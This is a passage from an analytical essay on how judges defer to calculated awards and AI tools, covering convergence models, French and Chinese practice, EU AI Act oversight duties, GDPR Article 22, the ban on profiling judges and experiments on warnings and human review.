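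Sums of money reveal more about a judge's view than yes-or-no rulings do. A judge who awards 9,300 euros when the tool shows 8,000 gives some indication of what she thinks the claim is worth, whereas a ruling that a contract is valid doesn't show how close she came to ruling the other way. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof by Lee that people who can choose from a continuous range of actions generally converge on the correct one. This makes permanent herding less likely for compensation than for bail, provided that judges adjust the tool's figure instead of copying it.

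### How far awards converge, and how slowly they change

A simple formula shows how convergence and delay are connected:

award = (1 − *w*) × the judge's own figure + *w* × the tool's figure

Here *w* is the weight of advice from the two-step experiments, which runs from 0 (ignored) to 1 (copied). Suppose judges' own figures for the same injury range from €80,000 to €120,000 and the tool shows €100,000. If *w* is 0.5, awards range from €90,000 to €110,000, and the spread falls from €40,000 to €20,000. If *w* is 0.9, awards range from €98,000 to €102,000.

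Suppose the right award is 100 but a coding error makes the tool show 110. With *w* at 0.5, awards range from 95 to 115. The strictest judge now awards 95 instead of 80, which is closer to the right amount. But the average award rises to 105, and adding more judges won't lower it, because the tool's error pushes every award in the same direction, whereas judges' separate errors tend to cancel out over many cases.

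The law responds to change more slowly for the same reason that awards converge. Suppose judges come to think that this injury deserves more, and the average of their own figures rises from 100 to 120. Each year, the tool's operator resets its figure to the previous year's average award, so in the first year it still shows 100.

| Weight on the tool (*w*) | Average award, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 10 |
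|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 110 | 115 | 117.5 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 102 | 103.8 | 105.4 | 113 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

After *n* years, the gap between awards and what judges think right is 20 × *w*ⁿ. At a weight of 0.5, nine tenths of the gap closes within four years. At 0.9, this takes 22 years. If the tool averages the past five years instead of one, awards adjust more slowly. At a weight of 0.5, they reach only about 112 by the third year, instead of 117.5.

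In this model, the law stops moving only if every judge copies the tool completely, which none of the court evidence suggests. But the model assumes judges keep believing that 120 is right. If new judges learn what an injury is worth by looking at the tool, their own figures will start near 100, and awards could stay there even if nobody gives the tool much weight. Those judges would see themselves as independent, and a study that recorded their own figures before showing them the tool's would find no deference.

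The result also depends on what happens to awards that depart from the tool's figure. An average weight of 0.9 could mean that every judge moves nine tenths of the way to that figure, or that nine judges in ten copy it and the tenth awards 120. The average award in the first year is 102 in both cases. But in the second case one award is well above the others, and the insurer will probably appeal it. If the higher court cuts every such award to 100, the law stands still even though a tenth of the judges disagree with it. If the higher court approves the 120 and other judges follow its ruling, awards rise to 120 almost at once.

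### The French case against reasoning from past results

In *Dix problèmes épistémologiques sur la justice prédictive*, Rouvière (2021) argues that treating case law systematically as a stock of solutions can only freeze its development and prevent courts from reinterpreting precedents. He says the judge already knows the possible solutions, because each side has asked for one, and needs lawyers to give her a reason to prefer one of them. A count of past results doesn't supply that reason. For example, no lawyer would tell a presiding judge that she will find for his client because the data show she is left-wing.

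Rouvière also warns against confusing statistics with probabilities. Even if courts have always decided a certain kind of case the same way, it doesn't follow that the next judge probably will. There may be plenty of data on bodily injury, but some questions, such as the meaning of an unusual contract, have few or no precedents.

He isn't hostile to legal software, and helped design a search engine himself. In his earlier article *Le raisonnement par algorithmes* (Rouvière, 2018), he wrote that algorithms which describe the relevant material could help make the law more predictable, much as the scanner deepened medical diagnosis without abolishing it. Courts sometimes reverse their own case law, which he took as proof that any solution can change. His two articles are compatible if the danger lies in treating a past result as an instruction. But it may be hard in practice to keep a description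 of past results from being treated as an instruction, since even loaded dice could sway junior lawyers.

Bordere describes two versions of the complaint that software "factualises" the law. The first is that a mass of lower-court decisions will drown out the rulings of the supreme courts. The second is that the programs treat legal rules and facts, such as a victim's age or occupation, as the same kind of information because both help to predict the result.

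This could matter, for example, in an invented database of 1,000 awards that average 100. The highest court changes the rule, and the first ten awards under the new rule average 120. The program's average rises only to 100.2. A lawyer would know that only the ten new awards count, because courts can change the law by authority without waiting for a majority of awards to reflect the change. A well-designed tool would discard the old awards, but someone has to notice the new ruling and decide which awards it affects.

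Bordere is sceptical about the argument. She points out that lower courts have always produced these decisions, and that nobody can say how far software has changed judges' reasoning without first establishing which judges will use it and how they already reason. In the 431 French texts she examined, written up to June 2022, the factualisation argument appears in 42 per cent of those by academics and 15 per cent of those by practitioners. The claim that such tools would have a "performative" effect on judges, which is close to the moutonnier effect, appears in 71 and 59 per cent respectively. These figures measure how often people made the arguments, not how often the effects occurred. She describes the threat to legal scholarship as perceived but not yet demonstrated.

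The court studies examined how judges responded to calculations, but none measured whether a legal rule had stopped developing. The idea that following calculations freezes the law therefore remains a prediction without measurements to support it.

Researchers could test the prediction if courts adopted a tool at different times. When medical evidence showed that an injury was worse than doctors had believed, researchers could compare how quickly awards rose in courts with and without the tool. A slower rise in courts with the tool would be evidence of delay, and no rise at all would look more like freezing. They would also have to track settlements, since the tool may keep the cases most likely to change the law out of court.

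### The case for consistency

A strong reply to the French critics is that, without the tool in the earlier example, two people with the same injury could receive 80,000 and 120,000 euros because different judges happened to hear their cases. The German judges who read the same shoplifting file also differed widely. Anyone who values such differences because they help the law evolve has to explain why one claimant should receive 40,000 euros less for that purpose. Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice whom Shadmehr and colleagues quote, wrote in 1932 that in most matters it is more important to settle a rule than to settle it correctly.

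A tool that keeps awards at 100 treats this year's claimants like one another and like last year's. But if judges have good reason to think the right award is now 120, it also underpays all of this year's claimants equally. The argument for consistency is therefore stronger when judges differ for no good reason than when they differ because some have noticed a change before the others.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study from the University of Haifa, tested whether AI systems would sentence more consistently than judges. The researchers gave two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, to 123 retired judges and to GPT, Gemini and Claude. They prompted the models with no examples, with a few examples or with instructions to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'.

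The researchers also claim that the models can be more accurate than judges. Since nobody knows the correct sentence, they used the judges' average as a benchmark, and all the models came closer to it than the judges themselves did. They call this a minimal standard and argue that a model that outperforms the judges on it is closer to any plausible correct sentence.

That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose five judges impose sentences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. The average is 6 years, and the sentences differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always says 5 years is only 1 year away, so it scores better than the judges. But if the correct sentence is 9 years, the model is wrong by 4 years, while the judges are wrong by 3.4 on average. A program that printed the judges' average would score perfectly on this benchmark, even if that average were the wrong sentence.

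The average is a reasonable guide if judges' errors are independent and as often too harsh as too lenient, but a poor one if most judges share a mistake, such as underestimating the harm done by a certain offence. The law then needs to change, but judging rulings by their closeness to the average would count against the first judge to notice the mistake.

Equal treatment requires different sentences for different cases as well as consistent sentences for the same case. The study used only two fictional cases, so it provides little evidence about whether the models respond to the many details that should distinguish one rape or assault from another. The judges also did not see the models' answers, so the experiment measured how much judges differ without a tool, but not whether a tool would reduce those differences.

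A model's consistency depends partly on its *temperature*, a setting developers can adjust to control how random its answers are. At a low temperature, a model tends to give the same answer each time, whether or not it is right. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) found that changing the temperature could affect how fairly language models judged cases. A model's size, release date and country of origin had no significant effect, so courts can't assume that a newer or larger model will be fairer.

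AI drafts might also slow legal change by giving precedent more weight than a judge would. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Posner and Saran varied whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions. One simulated appeal and one older model are weak evidence, but the result is some reason to test drafting tools on cases where a court should abandon an old rule.

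### Similar cases in China

China's courts have made consistency an official aim. In July 2020 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance, on a trial basis, that requires judges to search for similar earlier cases in certain situations, such as when the legal rules are unclear. The court designates some rulings as "guiding cases", which judges should normally follow, while most other similar rulings serve only as a reference. If a party relies on a guiding case, the judge must state in her reasons whether she followed it and explain why.

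Some Chinese courts have gone further and tried software that compares a judge's proposed result with earlier ones and warns of unusual deviations. The warning may also reach senior judges. In the earlier model of blame, this discourages judges from departing, because a judge may have to defend her decision to her superiors before issuing it.

A warning can also keep judges' disagreement out of the database. Suppose the software flags any award more than 10 above last year's average of 100, and every judge now thinks 120 is right. If they all award 110 to avoid the warning, the database records 110, with no sign that they wanted to award more. The next year they can award 120 without a warning. If the software allowed a deviation of only 2, awards would take ten years to reach 120. The permitted deviation therefore limits how fast the law can change, although whoever chose it may have thought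 of it as a technical setting.

There is little solid evidence on how Chinese judges respond to such warnings. A low rate of deviation in final rulings could reflect real agreement or awards that judges reduced to avoid a warning. To tell which, researchers would need the judge's first draft, any warning she received, the final ruling, and a record of what happened to judges who refused to change their rulings.

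## Can legal rules keep judges free to depart?

A rule can give a judge the right to depart from a calculated outcome, but the right is of little use if she doesn't notice that the outcome is wrong or if departing would be too burdensome for her. Lawmakers and courts have tried human oversight, limits on automated decisions, a ban on profiling judges, compulsory warnings and duties to give reasons. These rules address different causes of deference, and researchers have tested few of them. In the most direct test, a warning changed people's estimates of risk but not their decisions.

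### Human oversight in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, a *provider*, meaning the company or public body that develops such a system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and disregard that output when they think it is wrong. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention one explicitly.

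A court that uses the system is a *deployer*. Article 26 requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts and other deployers should still have to make people aware of the bias, as far as they control its causes.

Providers and courts control many of the conditions under which judges use calculated outcomes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, while the court decides how many files a judge receives and how long she has for each. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat their duty concerning automation bias as a mere notification requirement. A vendor might then add a paragraph on automation bias to the manual and consider the duty met, even if the judge has 40 files to finish by Friday.

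Article 14 mainly addresses the failure to check an output, and teaching students about automation bias only partly worked in Skitka's flight simulations. Awareness also doesn't help a judge who has spotted the mistake but fears being blamed for departing from the output. Article 14 ensures that she can disregard it, but a judge who isn't bound by a calculation could already do that.

Laux and Ruschemeier would like the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps through a checklist of its causes and remedies. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for the bias might be best, but expect lawmakers to find this too expensive to require for every high-risk system.

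### Which judicial tools count as high-risk

For courts, the high-risk category covers AI systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to the facts. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples, some of which are in the table. "Exempt" means a tool may fall within the category but is not subject to the high-risk duties because its task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving work a person has already finished.

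| What the tool does | Status in the draft |
|---|---|
| Drafts a ruling, or its reasons, from the case file | High-risk |
| Drafts small-claims decisions from case data and templates | High-risk |
| Finds similar cases and suggests text based on their outcomes | High-risk |
| Selects precedents by analysing the facts of the case | High-risk |
| Searches case law by keyword or area of law | Generally not high-risk |
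| Transcribes hearings or anonymises rulings | Not high-risk |
| Sorts incoming claims by type | Exempt |
| Improves the style of a ruling that the judge has written | Exempt |
| Checks a judge's finished draft for factual questions it doesn't address | Exempt |

A vendor can't take a tool out of the high-risk category just by requiring a judge to approve the result. The Commission also assesses linked modules together, so a vendor can't avoid the rules by selling the search and drafting functions separately.

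But the category depends on who is meant to use the tool, so software for the parties and their lawyers falls outside it. An insurer's lawyer can enter the facts of the 12,000-euro case into a commercial program and put the average of 8,000 in the written submissions. The judge then sees the same figure that a court's own software would have shown, but Article 14 doesn't apply. Even a student's number influenced judges in the German experiments, so there is little reason to think an insurer's figure would be harmless.

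The Act also covers only AI systems, which excludes printed compensation tables and spreadsheets that apply fixed rules written by people. So many of the 219 decision aids that Sayn and her colleagues counted in French courts probably fall outside the Act, although a number can anchor a judge no matter how it was calculated.

A third gap concerns software that warns a judge when her decision is unusual. Article 6(3) exempts some tools that detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, if they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely even on a tool meant only to support them, and that providers assess for themselves whether they qualify, without a prior check by an authority. A vendor of deviation warnings like those tried in China could argue that the judge had made up her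 mind before the warning appeared. The Commission might well reject that argument, because such a warning is presumably meant to make her think again.

These classifications may change. According to the introductory part of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

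The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for judicial tools from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Systems already in use by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If courts count as public authorities, a court that adopts a drafting tool in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could use it for more than two and a half years before the oversight rules apply.

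### Proving that a judge deferred

A provider that breaches Article 14 faces a substantial fine, but someone has to prove the breach. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that awareness is a state of mind, and suggest that automation bias, if it occurred, could be evidence that the provider or deployer had failed to make people aware of it. But the bias is also hard to prove, because a single decision will rarely be enough. Psychologists usually detect it in experiments with many decisions, and re-enacting a court's work that way would probably be too slow and expensive for a lawsuit.

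Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the information the system gave its users and how long each decision took. Suppose the log shows that a judge opened a 40-page draft and signed it 90 seconds later. An expert could say with confidence that she hadn't read it properly, but not that she would have decided differently if she had.

Even a randomised trial wouldn't help most individual litigants. In Dane County, the printout may have changed the outcome in roughly 28 of the 173 cases in which the commissioner and the tool agreed on cash bail, a chance of about 16 per cent for each person. None of them could show that it probably changed their own outcome, although the trial gives good reason to think it changed some.

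A regulator could act on evidence about the whole group without having to identify the 28. It could require a court to withhold the printout in a random share of cases, or to give judges more time for each file. Laux and Ruschemeier consider the Act's requirements for technical documentation and record-keeping important because experts would have very little to review without them.

### Decisions that rest on a calculation

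Other rules limit how far a decision may rest on automation. France has had one for courts since 1978, now in Article 47 of its data-protection act. If a decision involves assessing a person's conduct, the court may not base it on automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality.

This rule would probably prevent a French judge from basing detention on a score that is supposed to measure how dangerous someone is. It wouldn't apply to the 8,000-euro average, which concerns the value of an injury. It also leaves open what "founded on" means. A judge might detain a man because of his score but cite his three missed hearings, which are in the file and would be enough to justify detention. Her reasons would comply with the rule whether or not the score had changed her mind.

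Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies much more widely. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include processing that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Criminal courts come under a separate directive with a similar rule.

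The word "solely" makes Article 22 easy to avoid, because an organisation can have an employee approve each result. Laux and Ruschemeier note that it is unclear how much that employee must do, and almost impossible for an outsider to prove whether a human really made the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend. The court reasoned that people would otherwise lose Article 22's protection, because the agency would claim that it decided nothing and the bank could not explain the score. Laux and Ruschemeier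 conclude that a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible had full power to decide otherwise. On their reading, a deployer could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still breach Article 22.

"Draws strongly" is closer to the idea of deference than "solely" is, but the evidence in the case was how often banks followed the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. A bank manager who assessed the same applicants without scores would have refused many of them too. A test based on follow rates would raise more doubts about Catalonia's prison officials than about Dane County's commissioner, although neither rate shows how often the tool changed a decision.

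It is also unsettled how the ruling applies to judges, whose position differs from a private lender's. If it does apply, it would give them a reason not to follow a score blindly, because a party could challenge the decision on that ground, but also a reason not to mention the score. There seems to be no experiment on which response is more common.

### Rankings of named judges

SupraLegem was a French website that used machine learning to analyse the rulings of administrative courts. In 2016 one of its founders, Michaël Benesty, published figures on how often named presiding judges rejected foreigners' appeals against orders to leave France. The rates differed widely between judges applying the same law.

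In March 2019 the French parliament made it a crime to reuse the identity data of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of 300,000 euros. France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban, accepting that profiling could expose judges to pressure and encourage litigants to choose their court strategically.

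The ban can relieve public pressure on judges to stay near the average. If a website ranks a judge as the most generous in France, she may bring her awards closer to the average to get off the top of the list. Without judges' names, a website can't add up her awards to produce such a ranking. However, she knows her own awards and can still compare them with an anonymous average, as several judges did in the French software trial.

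There is also a strong argument against the ban. By hiding departures from view, it protects biased judges as well as independent ones. A man appealing against his deportation has good reason to care that one judge rejects nearly every such appeal and another accepts many. SupraLegem's figures couldn't prove bias by themselves, because the judges may have received different kinds of case, but the courts ought to be able to explain the difference.

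It may also hinder research on the moutonnier effect. The American studies by Angelova, Kleinberg and their colleagues required knowing which judge made each decision. French courts could perhaps give researchers code numbers instead of judges' names, but the codes would be easy to break in courts with few judges.

Nobody can say whether the ban has made French judges more willing to depart from calculated outcomes. It came into force before the courts had released most of their decisions, so there is no earlier period of widespread ranking to compare with the years since.

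### Warnings about the score

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. A trial judge had referred to Eric Loomis's high scores when sentencing him to prison, and Loomis objected that the company kept its formula secret. The court allowed judges to keep using such scores, but only with a written warning. Judges must be told that the formula is a trade secret, that the scores describe groups of offenders rather than individuals, that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates minority offenders as riskier than it should, and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.

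Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested whether such a warning works. They gave 50 past cases to 878 American lay people who had served on juries. The researchers knew which defendants had reoffended within two years. According to Max Planck Law's summary of the study, the warnings changed participants' risk estimates and their confidence, but not their decisions about whether to grant bail. Participants also became no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. Wording the warning plainly made little difference, even when the researchers added that the machine's predictions were not very accurate.

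A warning could change a participant's estimate without changing her decision. Suppose she refuses bail whenever she thinks a defendant is more likely than not to reoffend. If a high score leads her to put the chance at 70 per cent and the warning lowers her estimate to 60, she still refuses. The warning could change her decision only for defendants whose chance she had put just above 50 per cent.

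A general warning also doesn't show which scores are wrong. If a participant lowers every score by the same amount, the defendants stay in the same order, so she is no better at telling the risky ones from the rest. This may be why the warnings didn't help participants spot reoffenders.

The participants were lay people deciding closed cases with nothing at stake. A judge might read the warning more carefully, or might stop reading it after seeing it in dozens of files. An effect too small for the experiment to detect could also matter in a large court system. Still, the result is consistent with Skitka's finding that a reminder to verify did little, and it is the most direct evidence available on this kind of warning.

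A warning about the individual case might work better. The program that shows 8,000 euros could add that none of the cases behind the average involved a permanent injury, so the judge would know to look for one in the medical report. But if the program usually gives such warnings, she may assume that the report contains nothing unusual when no warning appears, which is the error of omission that Skitka's students made.

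### Reasons for departing and reasons for following

Besides requiring a warning, the Loomis ruling barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required them to explain which other factors independently supported the sentence, so a judge who follows the score must still justify the result without it.

Many systems, including some French scales, require judges to give reasons only when they depart from the calculated outcome. The parties then learn why their case is different, a higher court can examine the explanation, and the people who maintain the scale find out where it fails. But judges who follow the scale can write a shorter judgment, which in the earlier model means that a judge must be more confident before departing.

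Requiring judges to give equally full reasons for following a calculated outcome and for departing from it can restore the balance between the two, and China's rule on guiding cases does this on paper. The Cour de cassation enforced a similar requirement in October 2013, when it overturned a child-support ruling because the appeal court had based it on the justice ministry's reference table. The law required the appeal court to consider the parents' means and the child's needs.

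The 2013 ruling makes it risky to cite the table as the reason for an award, but a judge can still use the table. She can look up the amount, award it, and then describe the parents' salaries and the cost of the child's school meals. She may believe that those facts led her to the figure. A higher court sees only her written reasons, so it can't tell whether she used the table.

A duty to justify following a calculated outcome may have even less effect on a judge who has an AI draft, because the draft supplies the reasons.

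With some exceptions, Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person affected by a decision that relied on a high-risk system the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If this applies to a ruling, a litigant could learn that her award of 8,000 euros started as a figure produced by the system, and argue on appeal that the figure didn't fit her injury. But the right depends on the court knowing what role the system played, and the judge may be no more aware of its influence than the junior lawyers were of the influence of their loaded dice.

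No study has directly tested whether judges defer less to a calculated outcome when they must justify following it. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in which making pilots accountable for their use of automation had no significant effect on their performance.

### Deciding before seeing the figure

A court could also have the judge read the file and record a provisional decision before seeing the calculated outcome. This addresses both anchoring and the failure to check, because she has to form a view of the injury before she knows the average.

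Experiments support this idea more than they support warnings, since Green and Chen's participants and Agudo's both did better when they judged a case before seeing the advice. But the figure would still influence the judge somewhat. If she records 12,000 euros, sees 8,000 and moves the typical 30 per cent of the way towards it, she will award 10,800.

The AI Act slightly favours having the judge rule before the tool is used. In the Commission's draft, a tool that checks a judge's finished ruling for unaddressed factual questions is exempt from the high-risk duties, but one that writes the ruling for her is not. This gives vendors who want to avoid those duties a reason to build the checking tool.

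The main objection is the time it takes. Judges have to read the file to form a real view, and the court may have bought the tool to reduce that work. At the Brazilian pace of 8.6 rulings a day, spending 15 minutes with each file before opening the draft would take more than two hours. Busy judges might enter the first figure that came to mind, or just a placeholder. A court could instead ask for a first view in a random tenth of cases, which would take about 13 minutes a day. That would protect few litigants directly, but it would show roughly how often judges change their minds after seeing the tool's result.

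Someone would also have to decide who may see the judge's first view. If the claimant learned that the judge had recorded 12,000 euros and awarded 8,000, she would have an obvious argument for an appeal, even if the judge had a good reason for the change. Judges who expected this would record cautious figures or refuse to reconsider them. In France, where judges' deliberations are secret, the record would probably have to stay sealed, with only totals published.

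Another possibility is to show advice less often. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) designed a system that considers the person's own response and offers advice only when it is likely to help. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with this system than when they received advice in every case. A judge using such a system would have fewer numbers to resist and might give more attention to those she saw. But the system has to learn when advice helps, which is feasible for missed court dates but much harder for the value of an injury. The judge may also take the appearance of advice as a sign that she is wrong, which could make the advice harder to reject.

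### Control on paper

The Council of Europe's 2018 charter on AI in the courts has a principle of "user control" that rules out a prescriptive approach. Legal professionals should be able to review the decisions and data behind a result at any time, and they should not be bound by the result when a case has distinctive features. Litigants should learn in clear language whether a proposed solution is binding and what other options they have.

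The charter isn't binding either, but the right to check how a result was produced is useful. A judge who can open the cases behind the 8,000-euro average can see whether any resembles the one before her. She may not use that right, though, as the uncorrected worksheets in Maryland show.

In its 2025 report on AI, the Cour de cassation focused on which tools to adopt. It proposed assessing each possible use against ethical, legal, technical and economic criteria, and it favoured tools that the court develops itself. Its examples included searching case law and analysing the parties' written submissions. These tasks leave less room for deference than a proposed ruling does, though a claimant could still lose because a tool summarised her argument poorly. A court that builds its own tool controls both how the tool displays its results and how much work its judges have, so it can address causes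 of deference that the AI Act divides between provider and deployer.

Courts may feel little public pressure to make such control real. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Participants considered the algorithm's decisions less fair than the human's. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the recommendation and made the final decision, even if the human had hardly scrutinised it. This was true of white participants and of conservatives, but among Black liberals the review only narrowed the gap.

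Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. The participants may reasonably have valued having a person who could be held responsible, which even a superficial review provides. But having someone to blame doesn't help a litigant who loses because the judge adopted an algorithm's error. If people consider a 90-second review as fair as a careful one, a court can satisfy them without giving its judges more time.
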